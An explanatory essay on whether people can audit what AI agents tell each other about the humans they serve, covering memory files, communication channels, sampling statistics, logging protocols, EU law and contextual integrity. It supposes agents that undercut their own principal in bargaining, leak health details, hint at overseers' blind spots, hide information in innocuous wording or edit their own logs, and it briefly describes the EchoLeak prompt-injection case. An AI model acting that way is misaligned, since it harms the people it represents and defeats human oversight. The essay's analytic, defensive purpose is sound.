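# Can humans audit what AI agents tell each other about their human principals?

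## Agents, principals and the channels between them

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps. It uses tools such as a web browser or an email account and, increasingly, exchanges messages with other agents. Many agents work for a particular person. An agent that books travel for someone deals with hotels and airlines, which are starting to use agents too, so some of the messages between agents describe the traveler, including what she wants, what she will pay and perhaps what is wrong with her health. Agents can also tell each other about the people and programs that check their work. It is hard to say whether anyone can find out afterwards what passed between agents, because they can affect each other in several ways and only some of these look like messages.

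### What an agent is, and where it keeps a person

The agents discussed here run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes three parts of an agent. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness, which is ordinary software, turns that text into actions, such as opening a page or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold adds particular tools and services, including memory. The harness runs the model in a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes what happened and plans again. Reid and colleagues don't count a model that answers one question and stops as an agent, because it lacks this loop. They also caution that an agent "plans" in the sense that its output looks like what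 a planning human would produce. "Knows" and "tells" are best read the same way.

A language model can work directly only with the text in its current context, so anything an agent retains about a person between sessions must be stored elsewhere, often in a file. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has an optional file for this called USER.md, which it loads at the start of each session. OpenClaw's *User model* page says the file is for stable preferences, communication style, relationships and current projects, and that it should contain dated instructions ("Prefer concise progress updates during implementation work") rather than loose observations. The blank form, OpenClaw's *USER template*, has the heading "About Your Human" and prompts for what the person cares about, what annoys them and what makes them laugh.

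Other systems fill in the notes automatically. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes one, *Mem0*, which extracts notable facts from each conversation and then adds, updates or deletes entries. The paper criticises such systems for keeping the content of a claim but losing its status, such as who introduced it and whether the other party accepted it. An agent's guess about someone could therefore look the same in the file as something the person said. Repeated summarising makes this worse. The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which 27 agents share a group chat, email and documents. Each agent stops after 40 actions to decide what to add to its memory file, and condenses the file when it grows too long. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich observed that this process kept conclusions but dropped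 the doubts attached to them.

An agent can represent a person in its language model's activations as well as in the file. A language model is a neural network. It converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes the lists through dozens of layers, each of which recalculates them based on the surrounding words. These intermediate numbers are the activations. They last only as long as the computation unless someone records them. No programmer assigns them meanings, and a printout would show only columns of decimals. All of the model's processing of a request goes through these numbers, so if it treats a nervous traveller differently from a seasoned one, the activations differ before the reply does. The term "user model" covers what an agent represents about a person in both its notes and its activations.

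### Whom agents can talk about

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to. It distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests count but who give no orders. An agent can have several principals at once, typically the company that built a product on the model and the customer using it.

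Suppose a woman called Dana is going to another city with her brother and asks her assistant to find a room. The assistant has access to her files, which show that she has a heart condition. It writes to a hotel's booking agent. Dana is the assistant's principal, and the assistant may well say something about her. It may also say something about the hotel company, which is the other agent's principal, such as "they drop the price after six". Dana's brother is a bystander because neither agent acts for him, and he may never learn that the exchange took place.

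Another party is the overseer, whoever or whatever checks an agent's conduct. The overseer may be an employee of the assistant's maker who reads a sample of conversations, a program that scores them, or Dana herself if she opens the transcript. A remark about an overseer ("the reviewer only opens chats that contain a complaint") reveals a weakness in the checking, which is a different kind of harm from exposing someone's illness. People also differ greatly in their ability to find out what agents say about them. Dana can ask to see her assistant's notes, but her brother has no assistant in the exchange to ask.

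One small study, *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026), counted whom agents discuss. It sampled 1,500 posts from Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where AI agents post and humans watch, and used a language model to find evaluative talk about absent parties. The model found 37 such posts. About 65% of them concerned other agents, and 22%, or roughly eight posts, concerned the posting agent's own human. With so few posts, the true share could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large, and a public forum may be a poor guide to what an assistant sends a hotel. Still, agents do bring up their humans unprompted, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) identifies "my human" as one of the site's distinctive phrases.

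### Why agents write to each other

Some of the traffic between agents is delegation, as when a coding agent starts worker agents and gives each a piece of the job. Customer-service systems instead use handovers, in which a routing agent passes a query to a specialist agent. Companies that Reid and colleagues consulted usually pass on the full original context, which avoids misunderstandings and also gives the specialist agent everything the customer said. Assistants belonging to different employees can come into contact through a shared workspace, such as a calendar or a document, without anyone having deliberately connected them.

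Negotiation is the case closest to Dana's. In the bargaining experiments of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), each agent receives a card with its own side's values or costs and whatever it may know about the other side. Both agents see the full message history but not each other's private reasoning. Each agent therefore has facts about its own side that the other lacks, and it can reveal them in its messages.

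Common standards now exist for such exchanges. Under A2A (Agent2Agent), a client agent acting for a user can send messages to a remote agent without knowing its memory, tools or inner workings. More than 150 organisations support the standard, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes Huawei's phone assistant handing long tasks to agents inside apps, and shopping agents dealing with merchants' agents over products and prices. Both are the project's own accounts of its success. Reid and colleagues talked to companies in mid-2026 and found that they had plenty of agents but rarely linked them deliberately.

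Current travel services stop a little short of letting an assistant arrange a room directly with a hotel's agent. Booking.com has an agent that can book trips, as Dent (2026) reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, and some hotels use AI to answer calls to the front desk, according to Marketplace's *What role will AI play in travel and hospitality?* (2026). But the ChatGPT apps that Radisson and Motel 6 launched in July 2026 don't take payment, and Constantin (2026), in *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment*, cites a finding by the consultancy Accenture that only 9% of people want AI to buy things for them.

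### The channels

A channel is any route by which one agent's output can affect another agent, whether or not anyone meant it to carry messages. Dana's assistant could have five such channels.

- Free text, meaning sentences in ordinary language: "Do you have a quiet room for Friday?"
- Structured fields, which software reads like the boxes on a form. A2A messages can carry these alongside text, and a field such as "step-free access: yes" takes up one line.
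- Shared files or boards. The assistant enters "Dana, cardiology, Thursday 9.00" in a calendar that a colleague's agent also reads. Agents left the 70,000 messages that investigators had to read after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on a board of this general kind.
- Internal vectors. The assistant passes on activations it computed while processing Dana's medical file, and the other agent carries on computing from those numbers with no words in between, an arrangement that needs models connected for the purpose.
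- Side effects of actions. The assistant checks prices at three hotels, all within a few streets of the same hospital, and skips every room that has stairs. An agent that sees the searches has something to go on, although nobody has sent it a word about Dana.

An archive of chat text would miss the calendar entry and the pattern of searches alike.

### Four messages about Dana

Even in plain English, the assistant can convey very different things. Here are four messages it might send to the hotel's agent:

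1. "A room with two beds, Friday to Sunday, please."
2. "The guest has a heart condition and needs a room she can reach without stairs."
3. "Ground floor, please, and near a hospital."
4. "Hold your price. She gives in if you wait."

The request for two beds contains only what any guest would have to say, and the assistant could write it without opening Dana's files. The sentence about the heart condition states a private fact outright, and a search for medical words would catch it. "Ground floor, please, and near a hospital" contains no diagnosis. Someone visiting a sick relative might ask for the same thing, so the hotel's agent cannot be certain why Dana wants it, but the request still changes the agent's best guess about her health. "She gives in if you wait" is an appraisal of Dana that need not come from any document and contains nothing a filter for personal data would recognise. It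 works against the person the assistant is supposed to represent, and could cost her money even if it is false.

How far a guess moves has a standard measure. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Suppose, to keep the sums easy, that half the guests who write to the hotel have a heart condition and half do not. Before reading the message the hotel's agent faces exactly one bit of uncertainty about each guest. If assistants ask for the ground floor near a hospital for every guest with the condition and for nobody else, the request settles the matter, and the mutual information between request and condition is 1 bit. If they ask equally often for both groups, it is 0. Now let them ask for 90% of guests with the condition and 10% of those without. The hotel's agent, guessing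 from whether the request is there, will be right nine times in ten. The uncertainty that remains is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The number has two limits when applied to real agents. It describes a pattern over many messages, so nobody can compute it from Dana's message alone. They would also need to know how often assistants make the same request for people who are well. The number also does not measure harm. If only one guest in twenty has a heart condition, the initial uncertainty about whether a given guest has one is about 0.29 bits, so even a plain statement of every guest's diagnosis cannot score higher than that.

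Real agents carry information about people in this indirect way. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 agents on Moltbook with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared the two on 43 features, from favourite topics to sentence length. The agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. In addition, 34.6% of the agents explicitly disclosed something sensitive about their owners. The resemblance held among agents whose owners had written no public bio for them, but those owners may still have configured it deliberately, since the researchers could not see their private settings files. The cause of the resemblance matters little, though, to a stranger trying to learn about an owner from the agent's posts.

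### Why an assistant has to model the person it serves

The assistant needs to know about Dana, and sometimes to mention her, to serve her well. If it took no account of her heart, it might book her a place on the fourth floor of a building with no lift. Askell and Carlsmith list what a model has to infer about a principal in order to help: the immediate request, read neither too literally nor too freely, the goal behind it, and standards the person would never think to mention. Somebody who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to run, and would be annoyed to get it back in a different programming language.

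An agent can also fail by not using the information it holds about a user. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether an agent remembers a preference and whether it acts on it, and gives the example of an agent that can recall a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) requires negotiating agents to keep track of a user's preferences and honour commitments, but also warns that agents which disclose goals or constraints too freely will leak private information. OpenClaw's template addresses both concerns, telling the agent that "The more you know, the better you can help" and reminding it that it is learning about a person, "not building a dossier".

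Some of what an assistant knows therefore has to reach the other side. The hotel can't hold a step-free room unless someone asks for one. Dana may even prefer the message that names her condition, because she may want the night staff to know what to do if she collapses. Another guest with the same diagnosis would be furious to find it in a hotel's records. The wording alone doesn't show whether a message is acceptable, and this is also true of appraisals. "She says yes if you give her a day to think" is nearly the same observation as "she gives in if you wait", and it would spare her some pestering if it were sent to the agent that runs her own calendar.

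## What an audit would have to establish, and who can carry one out

An audit supports a stated conclusion about what agents communicated, with a known chance of being wrong. Suppose a consumer group suspects that travel assistants like Dana's tell hotels too much. It could test this claim: "Last June, at most one in a thousand of the assistants' messages to hotels revealed a guest's health for no good reason." The claim specifies a period, a set of messages and a kind of violation, and it could turn out to be false. The group also has to decide beforehand what counts as a good reason, because Dana and another guest with the same diagnosis might disagree.

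Companies already do several things that are easy to mistake for an audit. Logging stores a record of what a system did, but a company can log for years without anyone reading the records. A monitor is a person or program that checks messages as agents send them, or soon after, and may block one or raise an alarm. A month without alarms could mean that nothing improper went out or that the monitor missed it. Interpretability research studies how a network's activations give rise to its behaviour. An auditor might borrow its methods, but learning that a model represents guests' health doesn't establish what an assistant wrote to a hotel on 3 June.

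Some conclusions are much easier to establish than others. An auditor needs only one genuine message to show that the assistant disclosed Dana's heart condition. Showing that the assistant never or seldom discloses it requires the auditor to vouch for messages that nobody has looked at.

### Five conditions

To conclude that something didn't happen, an auditor needs access to the messages, a complete record, an unaltered record, a correct reading of it, and enough messages to support the conclusion. Any one of these can be missing even when the other four are present.

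An audit requires access to the messages between agents. After hearing from Dana's assistant, the hotel's agent writes to the chain's pricing agent, "Hold the rate, this one gives in." The hotel has stored the message intact and anybody could understand it, but Dana's side has no access to it. Her assistant's log covers only its own conversation with the hotel.

Even an auditor with permission to read everything can't read a message that nobody stored. The assistant's maker might hand over every word exchanged with the hotel but have no record of Dana's calendar entry or the hotel searches, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the hotel had no way to learn about her heart. Numbering the messages would reveal a gap within the chat, but not that a whole channel was missing.

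An employee, or an agent with permission to edit its own log files, might also alter a complete log before the audit, for example by deleting "She gives in if you wait". A common protection is to store a short digest with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous digest. Changing an old entry changes its digest and every later one, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest digest can detect the change. This protects entries only after they are written. If the assistant recorded a false summary of its message, the digests will still match, and the auditor would need the hotel's copy of the message to find out.

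The auditor also has to interpret the messages correctly, because even someone who has the right messages can draw the wrong conclusion from them. "Ground floor, please, and near a hospital" looks harmless to an auditor who hasn't seen Dana's medical file. The agents might also have drifted into a shorthand in which "flexible guest" means one who overpays, or an agent might hide information in wording that looks ordinary.

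Finally, an auditor can interpret each message correctly but read too few of them. If one in twenty of the assistant's messages were improper, a random sample of fifty would still contain no improper ones about 8% of the time.

### What the numbers allow

Take a pile of 70,000 messages, the size of the one that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, faced after the Hugging Face attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70 of them are improper. At a minute each, reading the whole pile would take one person nearly 1,200 hours. So the auditor first runs a classifier, a program that sorts messages into suspect and clean. It catches 95% of the improper messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

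- improper messages flagged: 0.95 × 70 ≈ 67
- proper messages flagged: 0.01 × 69,930 ≈ 699
- share of flags that are right: 67 / (67 + 699) ≈ 9%.

The classifier wrongly flags only one proper message in a hundred, but proper messages outnumber improper ones by almost a thousand to one, so about ten of every eleven flags are wrong. A monitor that blocked every flagged message would block mostly legitimate ones. False alarms matter less in an audit, because a person can read the 766 flagged messages in two working days, discard the false alarms and find about 67 of the 70 improper messages.

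The flags don't show how many improper messages the classifier missed. The 95% figure has to come from a separate test, such as planting improper messages and counting how many the classifier catches. Planted messages may well be easier to catch than the ones real agents write.

The auditor could instead skip the classifier, draw n messages at random and read them carefully. Suppose none is improper. If a fraction p of the whole pile is improper, the chance of drawing such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, the auditor looks for the value at which a clean sample would be a one-in-twenty surprise:

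(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Three hundred clean messages put the bound at about 1%, and 3,000 put it at about 0.1%. In a pile of 70,000, a rate of 0.1% still leaves room for 70 improper messages.

This formula assumes that the reader recognises every violation in the sample. If the reader recognises only half of them, the bound rises to 6/n. The formula also assumes that the auditor drew the messages independently from the full set. Three thousand messages from a few long conversations, each repeating the same fault or good behaviour, provide much less evidence than 3,000 drawn independently.

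Combining the two methods helps less than one might hope. In the example, the classifier leaves about 69,200 messages unflagged, of which three or four are improper. A random sample of 3,000 of these would probably contain no violations, but the auditor could then conclude only that no more than about 69 remain, which is about as many as the 67 already found.

Neither method suits Dana, who wants to know about one message. A random sample of 3,000 from the 70,000 has about a 4% chance of including it.

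### Who holds the messages

When one company runs both agents, it can normally inspect both. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. They contrast it with federated governance, where several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and with open environments, where no central authority governs the agents. At each step, an organisation has less access to the controls it needs. Dana's booking takes place in an open environment, unless the hotel and the assistant's maker have both joined a booking platform. Such a platform could require its members to keep logs and hand them over on request. Without one, a private auditor depends on both companies to do this voluntarily.

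Even if everybody has stored what passed through their systems, each party sees only part of the picture:

| Party | What it can see | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | The notes and transcript her assistant shows her | The hotel's later messages about her |
| The assistant's maker | Both halves of the exchange, and the files the assistant read first | What the hotel's agent did next |
| The hotel | Both halves of the exchange, and its own agents' later messages | Dana's files |
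| A regulator | Whatever it can order the companies to produce | Anything they didn't keep |

An auditor would need records from both companies to judge the request "Ground floor, please, and near a hospital". Dana's files show that the request hinted at a health problem, but only the hotel's records could show whether its agent inferred this and, say, raised the price.

If Dana instead runs an agent such as OpenClaw on her own computer, she holds its files herself. But if the agent calls a language model over the internet, the company that runs the model receives a copy of the text and may keep it for a while.

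### What the protocols encrypt, record and leave out

The standards that agents use to communicate settle few of these questions. A2A, the standard for messages between agents, requires live deployments to use HTTPS, the encrypted connection that protects ordinary web pages, according to the summary of version 1.0 in ai-era.pages.dev's *A2A Protocol*. HTTPS encrypts messages as they travel between the two servers, so anyone who intercepts them can't read them, but both companies have the plain text. An outside auditor therefore has to get the readable messages from one of the companies.

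A2A's own rules don't require either company to keep that text. The A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* leaves logging to the tools each company already uses for web traffic, and calls for safe storage of messages "if persisted by agents". It recommends, but does not require, distributed tracing, which attaches shared identifiers to each step of a job so that engineers can match records from different systems. This would help an auditor a great deal. The guidance also advises developers not to include or request unnecessarily sensitive information, but logs alone can't enforce that.

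A2A also hides each agent's inner workings from the other. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that, apart from the messages themselves, an agent gets only the other agent's card (a short file describing what it can do and how to reach it), a task number and the states the task passes through. Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* (2025) objects that the card includes nothing about privacy, and that agents can find and contact other agents on the fly. Dana's assistant might therefore deal with a company that nobody on her side has vetted. Hiding the agents' inner workings protects the hotel's pricing rules and Dana's medical file, but it also means that an auditor with a full copy of the A2A traffic would still lack the notes that explain it.

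Disputes about authenticity are also hard to settle. Version 1.0 covers signatures for agent cards, and servers must check who is sending each request. These measures help the hotel's server know whom it is dealing with at the time, but they don't give each message a signature that an auditor could check months later if the hotel's and the assistant's copies differ.

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, connects agents to tools and data sources, so it could carry Dana's calendar entry and the searches for hotels near a hospital. Its revision of 28 July 2026 removed the session identifier that tied a series of requests together, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to remember something between requests now issues a reference, which the agent sends back with its next request. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, this lets companies run MCP servers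 like any other web service, and the revision also deprecates MCP's logging feature, with a twelve-month window. That feature carried diagnostic messages from a tool to the agent's software, so companies can still keep their own records without it. Losing the session identifier matters more for an audit, because one search near a hospital reveals little. An auditor who wants to show that three searches belonged together must now rely on whatever other identifiers the companies stored.

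### What has to survive an incident

Stored messages are often not enough to explain why an agent sent them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that developers should by default keep every input and output of the model and of the software around it. These records include the user's instructions, the web pages the agent read, the reasoning text it produced and the actions it took, with timestamps. Investigators also need to know the model's version, settings and recent changes so that they can try to reproduce the behaviour. They need details of the tools as well, including the agent's permissions and the state of a tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

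EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could work out from the public advisories that Copilot's filters had failed to stop either the instructions or the leak. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as foreign and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning text. Even the reasoning text would be imperfect evidence, since it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its output.

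Companies delete much of this material quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept a limited default period but suggest that companies extend it when an incident needs investigating. They also suggest keeping logs longer from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases.

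That works for accidents people notice quickly. If Dana travels in June and learns in September that the hotel knew about her heart condition, a 30-day log will already have been deleted, because nobody had a reason to extend it in time. What agents say about people will often come to light late, if at all, so a short default retention period is a bigger obstacle to auditing it than to investigating an agent that wipes a disk.

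### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains duties that seem suited to such an audit. *Article 12*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has a similar duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* and must also assign competent people to oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that these people be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, resist trusting it too readily, and stop it.

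None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as deciding who gets into a school, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

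Dana's assistant will probably fall outside these rules even then. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Classification depends mainly on intended use, and booking hotel rooms isn't one of the eight listed areas. An agent that screens job applicants, and asks another agent about them, is much more likely to count as high-risk.

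Even for that agent, the Act doesn't clearly require a record of the conversation. Article 12 doesn't mention messages between systems. It requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, so a provider could argue that it only has to record that a message was sent, not what it said. Companies also have to keep only the logs under their own control, which leaves out whatever the other company's agent did next. The oversight duty offers a better argument for requiring a record, because it covers risks from foreseeable misuse, and the definition that Gardhouse and colleagues quote includes misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems. However, they doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems built to operate largely without people.

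The Omnibus also gives the European AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, powers closer to those of an auditor. For companies and systems within its remit, the Office can order access and explanations, require a company to keep all data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance, inspect premises and copy records. It can appoint independent outside auditors to help. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Office could use these powers to obtain agents' messages, but only to establish whether someone has broken the AI Act, and it may use what it collects only for the Act's purposes.

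The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is more useful to Dana and already applies. Under Article 15, she can ask any organisation that decides how to use her personal data whether it holds any, why, where the data came from and who has received it, and she can get a copy. This right applies whether a person or an agent wrote the words. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, that assessments of a person can be personal data. Dana should therefore be able to get a comment like "She gives in if you wait" from both the hotel and the assistant's maker.

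The right has gaps that matter here:

- It protects people. "They drop the price after six" describes a company, and a remark about an automated scorer describes a program, so neither gives anyone a right to see it.
- Dana's brother has the same right as she does if the messages identify him, but he has to know whom to ask. If Dana runs the assistant herself for purely private purposes, the GDPR doesn't bind her at all.
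- Other people's rights and trade secrets can limit the copy. The hotel might have grounds to black out its pricing rules.
- The right covers data that an organisation still holds. The GDPR also tells organisations not to keep personal data longer than they need it, so deletion may be perfectly lawful.

Many individual access requests can together amount to something like an audit. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers. A few hundred hotel guests could try the same, but the 3/n rule wouldn't apply to their findings because volunteers are not a random sample.

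This right may soon weaken. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that a pending proposal would let organisations refuse, delay or charge for requests by claiming that they are abusive or excessive, or by presuming that the person already knows the answer. The member states settled their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the present right of access stands until a new law passes.

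Data protection authorities have more power to investigate than any guest. The GDPR lets them carry out audits and demand access to all the personal data they need for their work, including other guests' messages. In principle, an authority could examine the hotel's and the assistant's records together, provided both companies come under EU law and have kept those records.

### The privacy cost of reading everything

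To find out whether an assistant exposes its users' illnesses, an auditor has to read about those illnesses. A full audit would reveal Dana's heart condition to a stranger even if her assistant had handled it perfectly. The auditor would also see the hotel's lowest acceptable price and the most each guest was willing to pay, which the two sides have good reason to hide from each other.

Keeping six months of messages in one place creates a risk, because they would be worth stealing. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a related danger with a user's calendar, finance and browsing agents. Even if each agent uses only the information appropriate to its task, a company that runs all three may combine the information they hold, or lose it all in a single breach. An archive built for auditing combines such information on purpose. Using a classifier reduces the number of messages that people read,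 but they still read many proper ones, which make up 699 of the 766 messages read in the example above.

These drawbacks are the argument for giving full access only to a few outsiders who are bound to secrecy and publish their conclusion but not the messages. Ezell and colleagues propose something similar for incidents, with redacted logs in the report and more complete ones for investigators who need them. An outside auditor could also compare the hotel's records with the assistant's without revealing either company's secrets to the other, which the companies couldn't do themselves.

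But limits on access can remove information the audit needs. If the companies black out the diagnosis in Dana's file, "Ground floor, please, and near a hospital" will look like an ordinary request to the auditor. If each company replaces her name with its own code, nobody can match her records across the two logs. Secrecy also means that Dana has to take the auditor's word for the result, and she has less reason to do so if the company being audited chose and paid the auditor and selected the messages.

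Much of this objection is to redaction and company control, and an audit needs neither. An auditor whom neither company chose could draw 3,000 of the 70,000 messages at random and read them in full, along with the files behind them. That would expose about 4% of the messages, and finding no violations would put the violation rate below about 0.1%, assuming the auditor recognises violations. Halving that limit would mean reading twice as many people's messages. Reading a sample in full still seems better than reading all 70,000 messages with the revealing parts blacked out, because an auditor who can't tell which messages are improper won't find the violations, however many messages they read.

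## What agents tell each other openly about people

Somebody has to decide what makes a message improper before an auditor can count improper messages. A message that anyone could read can disclose a fact about a person, allow the recipient to infer one, or pass judgement on the person. "The guest has a heart condition" discloses a fact, "Ground floor, please, and near a hospital" allows an inference, and "She gives in if you wait" passes judgement. Some sentences do more than one of these, such as "She's too frail for stairs", which both discloses a fact and passes judgement.

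Disclosures, inferences and judgements each call for different evidence. An auditor can check a disclosure against the files the assistant read, because the disclosed fact should appear there. To recognise an inference, the auditor must work out what the hotel's agent would conclude, which depends on the information it already had. A judgement is harder to check, because even a complete copy of Dana's records wouldn't settle whether she really gives in.

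### Judgement and gossip

*AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) argues that chatbots can gossip, both to people and to each other. It uses a deliberately minimal definition of gossip, which requires a speaker, a hearer and an absent person they discuss. The content also has to be "juicy", meaning that it isn't common knowledge and that it judges the person by some norm, usually unfavorably. "Pam is a liar" therefore qualifies, unlike the news that Devika has a cold.

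By this definition, telling the hotel about Dana's heart isn't gossip, although it may hurt her more than gossip would. "She gives in if you wait" has a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject, and it isn't common knowledge. It may not invoke a norm, since the hotel's agent could treat it as a forecast about price. But people who haggle see giving in early as a failing, and the hearer here is the party best placed to exploit it, so it seems fair to count the remark as gossip.

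Krueger and Osler think chatbots can gossip even though they are not conscious and lack human motives for gossip, such as bonding with the hearer or hurting the subject. A chatbot that has a chatty tone and remembers past conversations can make a human user feel that it is confiding in them, regardless of what happens inside it. This argument is weaker when two chatbots talk to each other, since neither can feel close to the other, and Krueger and Osler concede that such exchanges only partly resemble human gossip.

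An auditor can mostly ignore intent. The transcript shows who wrote what about a person and who received it, and the hotel can raise Dana's price whether or not anyone meant to harm her. Intent matters when someone has to fix the problem. If the hotel paid the assistant's maker for tips about customers, that is a matter for a court, but if the assistant wrote whatever seemed likely to close the booking, the maker needs to change the assistant's instructions or training.

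Krueger and Osler's main example also shows that a judgement can spread without any message between agents. In 2023 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, and Microsoft then restricted the chatbot. Chatbots from other companies later criticised Roose when people asked about him, and Meta's Llama 3 ended a long complaint with "I hate Kevin Roose". Krueger and Osler treat this partly as gossip between bots, but they say it probably happened because online discussion of Sydney ended up in other models' training data. An auditor with a copy of every message between agents might have found nothing about Roose.

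They also call gossip between bots "feral" because, they argue, a person who passes on wild stories loses the hearer's trust, and nothing similar restrains a bot. This is a conjecture, and a receiving agent could in principle reject an absurd claim. But chatbots do make up damaging claims, so an auditor can't assume that a remark about someone came from a file. ChatGPT, for example, falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery.

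### Who may know what, and on what terms

The usual framework for deciding whether a message is proper is contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, so sharing the same fact may be fine in one setting and wrong in another. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which uses the theory to build a privacy check for agents, lists five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the sender may share the information. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) states the rule that all five must conform to the norms of the setting.

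Dana's assistant sends all four messages to the hotel's agent, and all four are about Dana, so the verdict on each depends on the type of information and the terms.

| Message | Type of information | Does it fit the norms of a hotel booking? |
|---|---|---|
| "A room with two beds, Friday to Sunday, please." | Room and dates | Yes. The hotel can't make the booking without it. |
| "The guest has a heart condition and needs a room she can reach without stairs." | Health | Only if Dana would agree to it, and the hotel uses it to look after her. |
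| "Ground floor, please, and near a hospital." | A room preference, with health implied | Yes, if the hotel uses it only to choose a room. |
| "Hold your price. She gives in if you wait." | Her weakness as a bargainer | No. She sent the assistant to bargain for her. |

The message with the medical fact may be proper, while the one with nothing medical in it is plainly improper. *Capable but Careless* (2026) makes the general point that a violation is a breach of the setting's norms, so sending sensitive text isn't by itself a violation. Passing information on can also change whether sharing it is proper. If Dana agrees that the night staff should know about her heart and the hotel's agent then tells the chain's pricing agent, the second message is improper even though the first was fine, because the recipient and the terms of sharing have both changed.

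"Ground floor, please, and near a hospital" is the hardest of the four to classify, because what it reveals depends on what other information the recipient has. It is only a room preference to an agent with no other information about Dana, but close to a diagnosis to one that has seen Dana search for cardiologists. *PrivacyFlow* counts a message as a privacy failure if it leaves out the protected fact but gives enough context for the recipient to work it out. Applying that test requires knowing what other information the recipient had, which the assistant may have no way to find out.

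The theory also doesn't supply the norms. *Privacy Conductor* describes two ways to get them. Computer scientists have translated legislation into formal logic, and others have asked large numbers of people to judge short scenarios. An auditor could learn from either what is generally acceptable, but not what Dana in particular would mind. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a deeper dispute over whether the theory suits agents at all. Some researchers want to replace it because one instruction can set off actions across many services, and because there may be no settled norms for what agents tell each other.

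For hotel bookings that seems premature. People have long booked rooms through human travel agents, and everyone would understand why an agent shouldn't tell the hotel that a client is a pushover. It is harder to find a precedent for a public forum where AI assistants chat about the people they work for.

### What agents post about "my human"

Moltbook is such a forum. To find what agents there disclosed about their owners, Luo and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku, read 44,588 posts and flag personal information. They then removed any category of information that already appeared in the agent's public profile. This left 6,220 posts (14.0% of the total) from 34.6% of the agents.

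Most of these disclosures were mild. Three quarters of the posts revealed something about the owner's work, for example that he develops Android apps. About 4% of agents disclosed something about their owner's finances and 1% something about their owner's health. A few disclosures were serious. One agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts. Another described mental health treatment, although its owner had tweeted only twice, both times to share academic work. The 34.6% figure depends on how much agents write. Half of the agents had posted no more than twice, and among those with at least five posts the share was 47.9%.

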